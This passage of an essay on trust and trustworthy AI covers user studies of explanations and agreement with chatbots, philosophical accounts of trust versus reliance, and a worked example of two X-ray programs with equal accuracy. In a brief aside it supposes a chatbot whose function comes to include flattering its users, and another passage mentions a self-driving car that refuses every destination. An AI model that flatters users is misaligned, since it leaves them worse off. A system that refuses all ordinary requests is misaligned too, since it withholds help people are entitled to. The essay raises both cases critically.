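Explanations alone produced the most agreement, and sources alone produced the least. But people with only sources gave the most correct answers. If agreement were the measure of trust, a developer who wanted a more trusted chatbot would add explanations and leave out the sources, which would make its users wrong more often. (People agreed so often with wrong answers because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

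Participants could sometimes recognize a bad explanation. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. Agreement with these three wrong answers was 69.7%, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Otherwise, explanations for wrong answers seemed as good as explanations for right ones. When no sources were given, participants rated how well the two kinds justified the answer at 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7.

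Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science and mathematics problems that most of them couldn't solve. An explanation arguing for the AI's answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, acceptance of wrong answers fell to 46.9%. Each group had only 25 people, and each person saw four wrong answers, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% is about four judgements and could easily be due to chance.

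Cohen and colleagues found that explanations clearly helped people judge ChatGPT-5's answers to LSAT questions. They gave participants ten questions, chosen so that six of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. With only the AI's answers, participants agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. With the AI's own explanations, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Expert explanations from the study by Bansal and colleagues helped less. On visual puzzles, by contrast, people who saw a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

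With 20 people in each group, these results are only suggestive, but there is a plausible reason for the contrast. Users can check each step of an argument about a logic question against the question, but it is harder to compare a verbal description of a visual pattern with the picture. Explanations may therefore be more likely to produce warranted trust when users can check them.

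## Reliance and competence

People who act on an AI's answer rely on it, whether or not they also trust it. Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance, and so about whether an accurate program can be more than a good tool. Either way, the program has to be competent, meaning able to do the particular task someone needs in the setting where they need it. Machine learning metrics come closer to measuring competence than any other part of trustworthiness, but a single accuracy figure can miss much of it.

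### Acting as if something will work

Relying on something means acting on the supposition that it will perform as expected. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) quote a definition by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg that lets this something be a person, an object or a natural process. By this definition, drivers rely on their seat belts and farmers rely on the rain.

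A person can rely on something by supposing that it will work, without believing that it will. A walker chased by a bull may run across a rotten footbridge while thinking that it has only an even chance of holding. The bull gives the walker an excellent reason to rely on the bridge, but no evidence that the bridge is sound. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* presents this as a puzzle for theories that treat trust as a kind of reliance, because practical reasons like the bull can justify relying on something but don't seem to justify trusting it. One possible exception is what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* calls therapeutic trust, as when parents sometimes give a teenager an important task in the hope of making the teenager more responsible.

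Trust can also exist without reliance. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with machines, Lee and See (2004) point out that reliance depends on more than trust. Operators may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Kelsall goes further and denies that trust requires reliance. On this account, someone can trust a neighbour to look after a spare key without handing one over, as long as they believe the neighbour would keep a commitment to do so.

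### Kant's walks

Immanuel Kant had such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, imagines him sleeping in one day. His neighbours would have been disappointed, but they would have had no complaint against him, because he wasn't keeping his habits for their benefit. Suppose instead that Kant had promised to knock on one neighbour's door at half past three. His habits would be just as regular, but that neighbour could reasonably feel let down if he slept in.

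Baier concludes that trust is reliance on another person's goodwill, not merely on their habits, fears or self-interest. If someone poisons food at the local shop, customers may still have to buy there. They can rely on new security guards to deter poisoners, and on the shopkeeper to protect the shop's profits, without trusting any of these people.

Later philosophers often turned this into a test of whether a failure could count as a betrayal. Baier's own wording is milder, since she says people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most of the literature ignores the difference between betraying people and letting them down. Being let down is the better test, because a friend who forgets to bring the bread to dinner lets people down without betraying them.

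The test is about which reaction makes sense, which may not be the one people have. A neighbour who felt betrayed when Kant slept in would be making a mistake. Similarly, researchers who ask users whether they felt betrayed by a chatbot can learn how the users saw it, but not whether a chatbot can betray anyone.

### A stance or a commitment

Richard Holton (1994) located the difference between trust and reliance in the trustor's attitude. He described trust as reliance from the "participant stance", in which people treat others as answerable for what they do and are ready to resent or thank them. Kant's neighbours don't take this stance towards him when they use him as a clock. Holton doesn't require the trustor to have an opinion about the other person's goodwill, so his account can count as trust some relationships that Baier's would exclude.

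Katherine Hawley (2014) focused on what the trustee has committed to do. In one of Hawley's examples, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a colleague who misjudges quantities always brings too much lunch, and someone else eats the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague but has no right to feel betrayed when there are no leftovers, because the colleague never committed to providing any. If the two often eat together and discuss what the colleague will bring the next day, the colleague starts to look committed, and forgetting the food calls for an apology. A shelf can't commit to anything, so disappointment is the right reaction when it gives way under a vase.

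On all three accounts, a program that reads medical scans is more like the shelf than the colleague, unless machines can have goodwill or make commitments. But "trust" also has a weaker sense. Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, relying on someone and believing that they will do what is needed, from affective trust, which includes the expectation that they ought to do it and will do it for that reason. Only affective trust can be betrayed. Machine learning papers in which "trust" means expecting correct answers are about predictive trust at most.

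### Trusting a rope

Nguyen (2022), in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that we can trust objects as well as rely on them. A novice climber tests the rope, puts a little weight on it and worries all the way up. An experienced climber uses the same rope without thinking about it. Both rely on the rope and would fall if it broke, but only the experienced climber fully trusts it. For Nguyen, to trust something to do a task is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will. The experienced climber is disposed to accept immediately that the rope will hold and to deflect doubts about it, though a strong enough reason can still reopen the question.

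Nguyen accepts Baier's test and argues that objects can pass it. People who have lived through earthquakes write of the ground betraying them, and others feel betrayed by their shaking hands or failing memory. Nguyen thinks this happens because people make the things they don't question part of their own way of acting, so a rope failing is a little like their own body failing. This kind of betrayal involves no moral blame. Nguyen is describing another form of trust, not trying to replace theories about trust between people. *Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) similarly describes a basic trust in people, objects and surroundings that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs.

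Nguyen argues that talk of betrayal by the ground needs an explanation even if it is only a metaphor. People have to rely on the ground as much after an earthquake as before it, yet something in their attitude has changed. Trust in a rope is also more than trust in its manufacturer. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know what has happened to it since it left the factory, and the manufacturer's good intentions don't help with that.

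Nguyen's account suits AI well because it describes a change researchers could observe. Zanotti and colleagues report a similar proposal by Ferrario and colleagues, in which physicians trust a medical AI if they are willing to rely on it without monitoring it or otherwise seeking more information about what it can do. A hospital could record how often its doctors look at the original scan before accepting the program's reading, which agreement rates alone don't show.

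However, an unquestioning attitude may be a bad one. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Before people stop questioning something, they need good reason to think it can do the job. In research on workplaces, the standard account of such reasons comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something important, whether or not the trustor can monitor it. They compared 23 earlier accounts of what leads to trust, some with a single factor and one with ten, and settled on three:

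- ability, the skills and characteristics that let someone have influence in a specific domain
- benevolence, wanting to do good to the trustor apart from any profit motive
- integrity, keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable

A person can have any of these qualities without the others. Suppose an employee wants a mentor they can admit mistakes to. A brilliant and honest manager with no attachment to the employee might use those admissions to benefit the company at the employee's expense. A kind manager could accidentally do real harm to the employee's career by telling the wrong people in the company.

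Ability depends on the task and the situation. Someone who is excellent at technical analysis may be the wrong person to contact an important customer. Mayer and colleagues chose "ability" over "competence" and "expertise" partly because they thought those words suggested skills in one fixed domain.

They also reject the idea that trusting someone just means finding them predictable. A boss who punishes everyone who brings bad news is predictable, and employees respond by withholding it. A program can be predictably bad too, giving the same wrong answer every time it sees the same scan.

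Researchers who apply this model to AI have to adapt it, because Mayer and colleagues wrote it for relationships in which the trustor sees the other party as acting by choice, a description that fits managers better than software. The model's three factors are also perceptions, so a questionnaire based on it measures only how able and well-meaning a system seems to its users.

### Performance, process and purpose

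Lee and See identify three bases of trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does and how well, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence as bases of trust in people.

| Quality of a person | Basis of trust in a machine | Question about a program that reads scans | Machine learning measures that bear on it |
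|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | Does it read these patients' scans correctly? | Accuracy, Brier score, robustness tests |
| Integrity | Process | Does it look for signs of disease, or at accidental features of the image? | Explanations such as LIME's, some fairness and privacy tests |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Did its makers design it to help these patients? | Hardly any |

The match is loose, particularly in the middle row. A person with integrity keeps to principles, but a process can suit its task without involving any. The distinction between performance and process is still useful. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow labelled most of the photographs correctly, and its fault became obvious only when people could see how it worked.

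Most of the measures that papers present as trust or trustworthiness belong in the top row. The 2018 trust score, NetTrustScore and expected calibration error all compare a program's answers, or its confidence in them, with the correct answers. Benchmark suites cover more, but the names of their tests can be misleading. DecodingTrust counts recognising immoral actions as machine ethics, but this is a skill, and a model could have it and still behave badly, just as a con artist knows that fraud is wrong.

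There are reasons to concentrate on competence. Zanotti and colleagues point out that people who are sure of someone's goodwill may still not trust them with a task if they doubt their ability to do it. Users also seem to care most about competence. In the two experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II*, operators used automation in a simulated process control task, and their trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

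The philosopher Onora O'Neill's shorter test asks whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, and leaves out goodwill. Nguyen reports her objection to Baier that patients may trust a doctor simply for being professional. Even without goodwill, meeting this test takes more evidence than most metrics provide. Reliability means performing well repeatedly, which a single test can't show. Honesty has a rough counterpart in a language model, which is the match between its stated confidence and its internal estimate. For a program that reads scans, honesty is mostly a matter of what its makers tell hospitals about how they tested it.

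### Two programs with the same accuracy

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Each got 900 of the same 1,000 test scans right, an accuracy of 90%. All the test scans came from patients under 70, but 40% of this hospital's patients are older. For older patients, program A is still right 90% of the time, while program B is right only 60% of the time. On the hospital's own patients, A will be right 90% of the time and B will be right

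0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78

or 78% of the time.

The hospital can't tell the programs apart by their accuracy figures. Adding a few older patients to the test wouldn't help much. If 50 of the 1,000 scans came from people over 70, B's expected accuracy would fall only to 88.5%, and each program's figure has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Reporting results for the older patients separately would make the difference clear, since A would get about 45 of the 50 scans right and B about 30.

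A doctor who knows only the 90% figure has limited grounds for relying on either program. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, explain that developers set test data aside to check whether a program can handle examples it didn't learn from. The doctor can therefore expect either program to be right about nine times in ten on patients like those in the test, scanned in a similar way. The figure doesn't give the chance of a correct answer for any particular patient or show what kinds of mistakes to expect. If 100 of the 1,000 test scans showed pneumonia, a program that called every scan healthy would also be 90% accurate.

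A doctor who uses A for an 80-year-old patient will usually get the right answer, but the accuracy figure gave the doctor no reason to expect that. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, trust in A for this patient would be well-grounded but not justified, because A is trustworthy but the doctor has no good evidence that it is. If the same doctor relied on B with the same evidence, the results would be poor.

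Toreini and colleagues quote a longer version of "A trusts B to do X", from the management researchers Dietz and Den Hartog, that adds "when Z pertains". For program B, Z would include the patient being under 70. A hospital that knew this could rely on B for its younger patients and send older patients' scans to a radiologist. Without that condition, doctors might stop questioning B after months of good results on younger patients, and would then be less likely to notice its mistakes on older ones.

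The two programs differ only in competence. The hospital can see that B is the worse choice without considering B's honesty or its makers' goodwill. A paper that called B "trustworthy" because of its 90% accuracy would narrow the meaning of both competence and trust.

### Can a technique show benevolence?

Toreini and colleagues also make the best case that machine learning can cover more than ability. They start from the three factors in the model by Mayer and colleagues, plus predictability, which Dietz and Den Hartog added. Then they sort techniques for making AI trustworthy into four classes:

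- fairness techniques, which detect or prevent discrimination
- explainability techniques, which help people understand a model's outputs
- auditability techniques, which let outsiders check and challenge a model
- safety techniques, which keep a model working as intended when someone attacks it

They treat accuracy as essential too, but as evidence of ability that doesn't necessarily satisfy the other qualities.

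Some of the connections are convincing. Records of how input data influenced a model's outputs can make its behaviour more predictable. A fairness rule built into a lending program makes it follow a principle that applicants may accept, which is close to integrity.

The case for benevolence is much weaker. Toreini and colleagues rate, by their own judgement, how important each of the four classes is for "humane", "environmental" and "technological" qualities, a division they take from research on trust in technology. They don't match the classes one by one to ability, benevolence, integrity and predictability. Fairness and explainability get high ratings for humane qualities. Despite the name, they define these qualities by what attracts people who are willing to take risks, which depends on those people's personality, culture and past experience, and on whether they can try the product out.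 A product such as a slot machine could therefore have strong humane qualities without any benevolence towards its users.

Toreini and colleagues also suggest that ethical machine learning would emphasise benevolence. This doesn't fit the original definition of benevolence, which requires the trustee to want to do good to the trustor for reasons other than profit. A bank might add a fairness rule to its lending program only because it fears a lawsuit, and the program would behave the same way as if the bank cared about its customers. Applicants could rely on the program as Baier's customers rely on a shopkeeper who is worried about profits.

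Toreini and colleagues accept part of this. They write that people can assess the benevolence or integrity of an opaque model only indirectly, through the organisation that develops or uses it, and that such trust is hard to justify after scandals like Facebook's with Cambridge Analytica. For the pneumonia programs, the evidence would be about the companies that made them, and no test of the programs themselves could provide it. That evidence could include whether B's makers knew that it did badly on older patients, and whether they warned hospitals even when a warning would cost them sales.

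It isn't clear that companies can have goodwill either. Karen Jones uses a broad notion of having a will that includes firms and government bodies, so they too can be trustees. Hawley was more sceptical. Bennett (2023) explains in *Trusting groups* that Hawley's main reason was that the distinction between trust and reliance, central to many theories of trust between people, doesn't apply to trust in groups. If Hawley was right, a hospital can ask whether B's makers are likely to warn it about the program's faults, but there is no further question about whether they deserve its trust.

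## Goodwill and commitment

Tests of AI systems barely address goodwill, and some philosophers explain this by saying that the systems have none. They conclude that no AI system can be trustworthy, however well it performs. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group behind the European Union's guidelines, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

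Metzinger also called trustworthy AI a marketing story that industry had invented. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, separates this complaint from the complaint that the phrase makes no sense. The two need separate answers because whether a phrase makes sense doesn't depend on the motives of the people who promote it.

### The argument that AI cannot be trustworthy

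The conceptual complaint depends on an argument with two premises:

1. Trust differs from reliance because the trustor expects the trustee to act from goodwill or from a commitment to the trustor.
2. AI systems have neither goodwill nor commitments.

If both are true, AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) defends this conclusion by comparing three accounts of trust. On all three, the trustor is confident that the trustee will do something, thinks the trustee is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if the trustee fails. The rational account requires nothing more, so people can have this kind of trust in AI. The affective account adds that the trustee acts from goodwill. The normative account adds that the trustee has a commitment to the trustor and is responsible for keeping it. Ryan argues that AI can't meet either of these added conditions, and that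 the rational account describes reliance rather than trust. Ryan uses the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Women who know this can predict his behaviour, but it would be odd to say that they trust him.

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, applies the argument to medicine. A man in chronic pain both relies on and trusts the family doctor who has supported him for 15 years. Hatherley argues that an AI system has no motives, so relying on it can't be like relying on the doctor. If the system made a fatal misdiagnosis, people would blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital rather than the system itself.

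Zanotti and colleagues explain that, on this view, asking whether AI is trustworthy makes no more sense than asking what colour a number is. The view therefore doesn't imply that AI is untrustworthy in the way that a swindler is.

Hatherley thinks patients could lose something as a result. If programs become more accurate than doctors, doctors will be obliged to defer to them, and patients will depend on something they can't trust. How much patients would lose depends on what is left for the doctor to do. Hatherley accepts that little would change if AI remained a tool like a stethoscope. Even a doctor who always accepts the program's diagnosis can help a frightened patient choose between treatments, and can do so out of concern for that patient.

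### Relying on goodwill without trusting

The first premise comes mainly from Baier, who describes trust as reliance on another person's goodwill. This goodwill can be minimal, as when people in a nearly empty library trust the strangers among the shelves not to attack them. But goodwill isn't enough to make someone trustworthy. In another of Baier's examples, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. The babysitter may mean well, but has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to them.

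In 1996, Karen Jones argued that to trust someone is to be optimistic about their goodwill and competence, and to expect them to respond well to being counted on. On her account, you trust a neighbour to feed your cat if you expect your dependence on them to be one of their reasons for turning up. This optimism also affects how people interpret events. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who assumes that a friend is late because she doesn't care about their feelings already distrusts her. Jones concluded that trusting "is not an attitude that we can adopt toward machinery".

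Confidence tricksters are a problem for both versions. Suppose a man at a railway station lies to a kind stranger, telling her that a thief has taken his wallet and he needs the fare home. He relies on her goodwill, and he tells her he is counting on her because he expects that to move her. But he doesn't trust her in any ordinary sense, since he is cheating her. Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, argues that many accounts of trust have this problem, and proposes to solve it by connecting trust to relationships that have their own norms, such as friendship and parenting.

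The trickster case doesn't help defend trustworthy AI. It shows that relying on goodwill isn't sufficient for trust, but the first premise requires only that goodwill, or something like it, be necessary. If anything, Cogley's remedy makes trust in AI harder to defend, because a program that reads scans isn't a friend or parent to anyone.

### The surgeon who doesn't care

A better counterexample is a professional indifferent to the people they serve. A surgeon might find patients tedious and forget their names, but always operate carefully because they find careless surgery offensive. Many patients would trust this surgeon with their lives. If they are right to, trust doesn't require goodwill towards the trustor.

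Baier could reply that a surgeon who takes such care must have at least minimal goodwill. But if any conscientious work counts as goodwill, the word no longer explains much. Ryan has an easier answer, because the normative account already covers the surgeon, whose commitment to patients doesn't depend on liking them. The first premise has to include "goodwill or commitment" because the surgeon would refute a premise that required goodwill alone.

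Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, want to leave motives out of the account of trustworthiness altogether. They quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who observed that people often trust someone while knowing little about that person's psychology. That is true, but it doesn't make the psychology irrelevant. Patients who know nothing about a surgeon's motives may simply assume that they are decent. If they learned that the surgeon was careful only because a blackmailer was threatening to expose any mistake, many would want a different surgeon, even one with no better record of successful operations. They might reasonably worry that the surgeon would become careless once the threat ended.

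### Hardin's automaton and Hawley's commitments

Russell Hardin, the source of "A trusts B to do X", replaced goodwill with encapsulated interest. For Hardin, you trust someone when you believe that your interests have become part of theirs, so that they consider your interests because they are yours. Potter's employer fails this test because he avoids harming the women on his staff only to protect himself.

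Hardin considered a machine much like what AI companies now try to build. As quoted by Hatherley, he wrote that he "would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover his interests and try to serve them, though he might come to rely on it heavily. Hardin's definition suggests a reason. Your interests can become part of another party's only if that party has interests of its own, and it isn't clear that the automaton has any.

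Katherine Hawley's account has fewer psychological requirements for the trustee. Her 2019 book describes trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. In her view, trustworthy people are careful about what they take on and diligent about doing it. Their motives don't matter, so the indifferent surgeon qualifies.

Simion and Kelp think the commitment account fails for programs, even if a program's design counts as its commitment. Suppose a cancer-detection program is so poorly designed that it can't recognise the most common tumours. It does everything its designers planned, so it keeps all its "commitments", but nobody should call it as trustworthy as a program that finds those tumours. Hawley answered the equivalent problem for people by saying that someone who takes on a role, such as a doctor's, indirectly takes on the commitments that go with it. Simion and Kelp reply that a particular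 program has a design plan, but the general kind "cancer-detection program" doesn't, so the extra commitments have no source.

Another objection is that a program can avoid breaking commitments by never making any. A self-driving car that refused every destination would never break a commitment, but it would be less trustworthy than a car that usually got its passengers where they asked to go.

The car is a good objection to Hawley's account as a theory of trustworthy machines. The cancer program is less damaging, because Simion and Kelp are criticising their own adaptation of the account. Hawley's idea works well if the commitment belongs to the manufacturer. A company that sells hospitals a cancer detector has told them that it detects cancer, so if the detector misses the most common tumours, the company hasn't kept its commitment.

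### Trustworthiness without motives

Simion and Kelp propose that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations. They argue that machines have obligations of a kind, because anything with a function can perform it well or badly. We can say that a heart that beats too slowly isn't doing what it's supposed to do without attributing a motive to it.

On this account, a function can come from design or from history. A design function is what the designer intended. An etiological function is an effect that helps explain why things of that kind still exist. Cutting is the function of knives because earlier knives cut things, which benefited people, and that is part of why there are still knives. When the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes precedence. The badly designed cancer program works as designed but is untrustworthy because it fails to do what explains why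 cancer-detection programs exist.

This account gives a reason for including a quality on a list like NIST's or the European Commission's. Simion and Kelp suggest that a program that scores people for loans ought to be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their chances. A program that diagnoses a complicated illness may not need to be explainable to patients, who would understand little of the explanation. The account at least offers a way to start working out which qualities matter for which system, which the general lists don't settle.

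Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup both objected that YouTube's recommendation system could perform its function perfectly, by keeping people watching, while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion (2024) accept this in *Trustworthy AI*. They reply that such a system would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as someone can be a trustworthy gang member by promptly carrying out the murders the boss orders. On their view, moral rules apply to how people use the system but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

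The reply is consistent, but it strays far from what most people want to know. In "A trusts B to do X", A is the viewer, but X is keeping the viewer watching, which is the company's goal and probably not something the viewer ever asked for. The same could happen with chatbots. If people keep using a chatbot partly because it flatters them, and this helps explain why the company keeps offering it, flattery could become part of the chatbot's function. A chatbot that reliably flattered its users would then be trustworthy in one respect, even though the flattery left them worse off.

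The accounts differ most clearly on two cases, the indifferent surgeon and a program that reads scans accurately. The last two columns show the answers each account seems to imply.

| Account | What the trustee needs | The indifferent surgeon | The accurate program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baier | Goodwill towards the trustor | Doubtful | Not trustworthy |
| Jones | Goodwill, competence, and being moved by the trustor's dependence | Doubtful | Not trustworthy |
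| Hardin | Interests that include the trustor's | Doubtful | Not trustworthy |
| Hawley | A record of keeping commitments, whatever the motive | Trustworthy | Depends on whether a program can have commitments |
| Simion and Kelp | A disposition to meet obligations, including those that come from functions | Trustworthy | Trustworthy at reading scans |

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, similarly argues against Hatherley that at least one philosophical account of trust can apply to medical AI. Hatherley therefore needs to defend the claim that trust requires goodwill or responsibility against accounts that require neither, because the conclusion doesn't follow just from trust being more than reliance.

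Kelp and Simion offer two further reasons to prefer an account on which AI can be trustworthy. The first is that people talk about trusting their own well-kept car and distrusting a neighbour's wreck, and anyone who thinks this talk is mistaken has to explain it. The second is that some programs, they argue, are now much better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and patients who don't trust these programs may refuse to rely on them. The first reason has some weight, but people also call cars stubborn, so their talk of trusting cars may not be literal. The second is weak. The benefit of patients accepting good diagnoses is a reason to show them evidence that the program works, and they can accept that evidence without any view about whether machines deserve trust.

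### What would count as goodwill in an AI system

The second premise looks obvious for a program that reads scans, but less obvious for a language-model assistant that a company has trained to act for its user, and that can carry out long tasks and change its plan when something goes wrong.

Ryan and Hatherley support the premise in different ways. Hatherley writes that AI systems "lack motivation entirely". Ryan accepts that developers might give AI something like motivational states, but denies that it could feel anything, and argues that nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing. If an assistant keeps looking for a cheaper train ticket after its first three attempts fail, it is natural to describe it as having a goal, at least in a thin sense. This challenges Hatherley's claim more than Ryan's, because the assistant's persistence doesn't show whether it feels anything.

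Ryan was also writing about narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and described artificial agents as following criteria that people put into their design. This description fits a language model poorly, because its developers reward some kinds of answer and discourage others, and often can't predict what it will do. Hardin's phrase "fully programmed" fits poorly for the same reason. Still, a system can be hard to predict without caring about anyone.

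An assistant with a stable disposition to give weight to its user's interests would do more than produce helpful answers. If a user who had mentioned using a wheelchair asked for the cheapest flight, the assistant would check the connection times without being told to. It would recommend a rival's product when that product suited the user better. It would also avoid overriding the user's choices for their own good. If asked to tidy the user's calendar, it wouldn't cancel dinner with a difficult relative just because it had concluded that the user would be happier at home.

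Such a disposition would meet some of the conditions for goodwill. Baier contrasts goodwill with dependable habits and with motives "not directed on one at all". Kant's walks had nothing to do with his neighbours, but the assistant's behaviour would be directed at its user and change with the user's interests. The assistant could even appear to meet Jones's requirement, for example by checking a dosage twice after the user says there is nobody else to ask. On one view, it wouldn't have to be a moral agent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust says we need not assume that goodwill is a moral motive, and people often help their friends out of fondness rather than duty.

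Ryan would still consider this only an imitation of caring. So the disagreement is about whether goodwill is only a matter of what someone is disposed to do for another person, and why, or also requires feeling.

There are two reasons to think that feeling matters, and they apply to different uses of AI. The first is that feeling may make a disposition dependable. People who care about a friend usually keep helping in situations that neither of them foresaw, and when helping requires sacrifice. But if dependability is what matters, a disposition that was equally dependable without feeling would do just as well, and users could reasonably want evidence that it is stable instead of evidence of feeling. The second reason is that people value being cared about for its own sake. The patient with chronic pain would lose something if he learned that his doctor had felt nothing for him in 15 years,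 even if every prescription had been right. That loss would matter a great deal to someone who treats a chatbot as a companion, but very little to someone who wants help with a tax return.

A language model can write "I'll remind you on Friday", which looks like a promise, but on Ryan's normative account a real commitment requires two more things. First, the trustee must be able to judge when breaking trust is right, as when a friend's secret is that he has kidnapped a politician. Assistants that refuse harmful requests do something that at least resembles this. Second, the trustee must be an appropriate target of blame, and assistants come much less close to meeting this condition. If the reminder never comes, the user can complain to the company, which can apologise, pay compensation or fix the fault. The model can write an apology, but it has nothing to lose and cannot make amends itself.

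The second premise is therefore more open to doubt when it concerns goodwill than when it concerns responsibility. Zanotti and colleagues set aside machines with intentions, consciousness and free will as conjectural, and assume that current systems have no motives of the relevant kind. That assumption is reasonable for their purposes, but it leaves out intermediate cases, where a system has a disposition directed at its user but no accompanying feelings.

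### Trusting the people behind the system

One response is to accept the argument and say that "trusting AI" really means trusting people. Someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse is trusting the engineers who built it and the workers who maintain it. Freiman describes several versions of this view. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argues that trust is possible only between peers, that people and AI systems aren't peers, and that we don't need to trust AI anyway. Companies and governments are also complicated and autonomous, yet they can keep records of who did what, and others can hold them to account.

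Ryan applies the idea to eBay. Users rely on the website to work and on its algorithms to show them relevant products, but they trust the company, or the people who work there, to protect them from fraud and deal with those who commit it. If one of the algorithms harms a user, the developers or the people who deployed it have broken that user's trust by not taking adequate precautions.

Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine that learns and acts in ways its makers can't control. Ryan thinks that accepting this would benefit manufacturers. If a self-driving car crashed because of a fault in its decision-making, the company could blame the car and would have less reason to test the next one properly. This is a good practical argument for keeping responsibility with people who can act on it, rather than assigning it to AI. But it doesn't show that "trustworthy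 AI" is meaningless, since people could use the phrase and still hold the manufacturer liable.

In *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), Fei Song combines the two kinds of dependence, arguing that a trustworthy AI network needs both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even if every person in it means well and every machine works, as in systemic racism. For example, a hospital with kind doctors and accurate scanners might book appointments in a way that shuts out people who work nights. So someone has to check what the parts do together, as well as checking each part separately.

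Moving trust to companies helps only if the companies deserve it, and many people doubt that they do. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (August 2026) reported on surveys from both sides of the Atlantic in which the public was wary of AI and trusted its makers even less. These surveys measure attitudes, and the public could be mistaken about particular companies. But this distrust is a problem for any company that hopes to make people comfortable with its AI by asking them to trust the company instead.

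Users also need something to base their trust on. Freiman reports a proposal by Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong, who think trust in AI is plausible only if it includes the people involved. Among other things, they would require disclosure of how a system works and what its goals are, including the financial interests behind it, none of which an accuracy score shows.

### A separate kind of trust

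The other reply to the argument is that trust in AI and trust in people are different but share a core. Zanotti and colleagues take this view because they want to keep what "trustworthy AI" adds to "reliable AI". For example, a skin-cancer program can do very well in testing but worse on dark skin because too few of its training images showed it. Calling the program unreliable for those patients describes only part of the problem. It leaves out who chose the training images, whether anyone can see how the program reaches its answers, and who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

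They identify three things that the two kinds of trust have in common:

- reliability is the basis of both
- in both cases reliability isn't enough, and the rest has an ethical side
- both offer some further assurance to a trustor who is vulnerable and can't be certain of the outcome

Zanotti and colleagues illustrate trust between people with a colleague called Jessie, who holds an old ladder while someone climbs it. The climber may have seen Jessie hold ladders before, but also knows that Jessie has a moral obligation not to let them fall on purpose. For an AI system, Zanotti and colleagues look for this further assurance in fairness, transparency, human oversight and respect for the user's autonomy.

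Their account doesn't model trust in AI on trust in people, so the argument from goodwill doesn't affect it. They deny that it leads to a special kind of trust for lifts and thermostats, because AI systems act with more autonomy, often in ways nobody can inspect, and affect important decisions.

The third shared feature is the weakest part of the proposal. Jessie has an obligation, knows about it, and can feel its force halfway up the ladder, whereas a program's fairness comes from its developers, and any obligation to keep it fair is theirs. So the assurance seems to come from the people behind the system. Zanotti and colleagues might accept this, since they count human oversight as part of what makes AI trustworthy. In that case, the two ways around the argument differ mostly over whether to call the program or its makers trustworthy.

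Part of this debate is about which words to use. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* treats it as conceptual engineering, deciding what a concept should do and then adjusting it. The paper requires, among other things, that a concept of trust distinguish trust from reliance and fit people's emotional responses. Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, examines the legal, communicative and psychological reasons institutions might give for using the phrase "trustworthy AI" despite the criticism. Ryan and Hatherley would both prefer "reliable AI". Freiman sympathises but expects them to lose, because "trustworthy AI" is already in policy documents around the world, and thinks philosophers would do more good by asking who holds power over AI and why some people distrust it.

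The term "reliable AI" would be harder to misuse than "trustworthy AI." A paper that measured a classifier's errors and called the classifier "more reliable" would claim only slightly more than it had shown. But if the European Commission's seven requirements went by that name, readers might not guess that they include compensation for people a system has harmed.

### Two assistants with the same advice

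Suppose two companies offer assistants that help people invest their savings. Over a year, both assistants answer the same 200 questions and give the same good advice. They have the same accuracy, confidence calibration and rate of user agreement.

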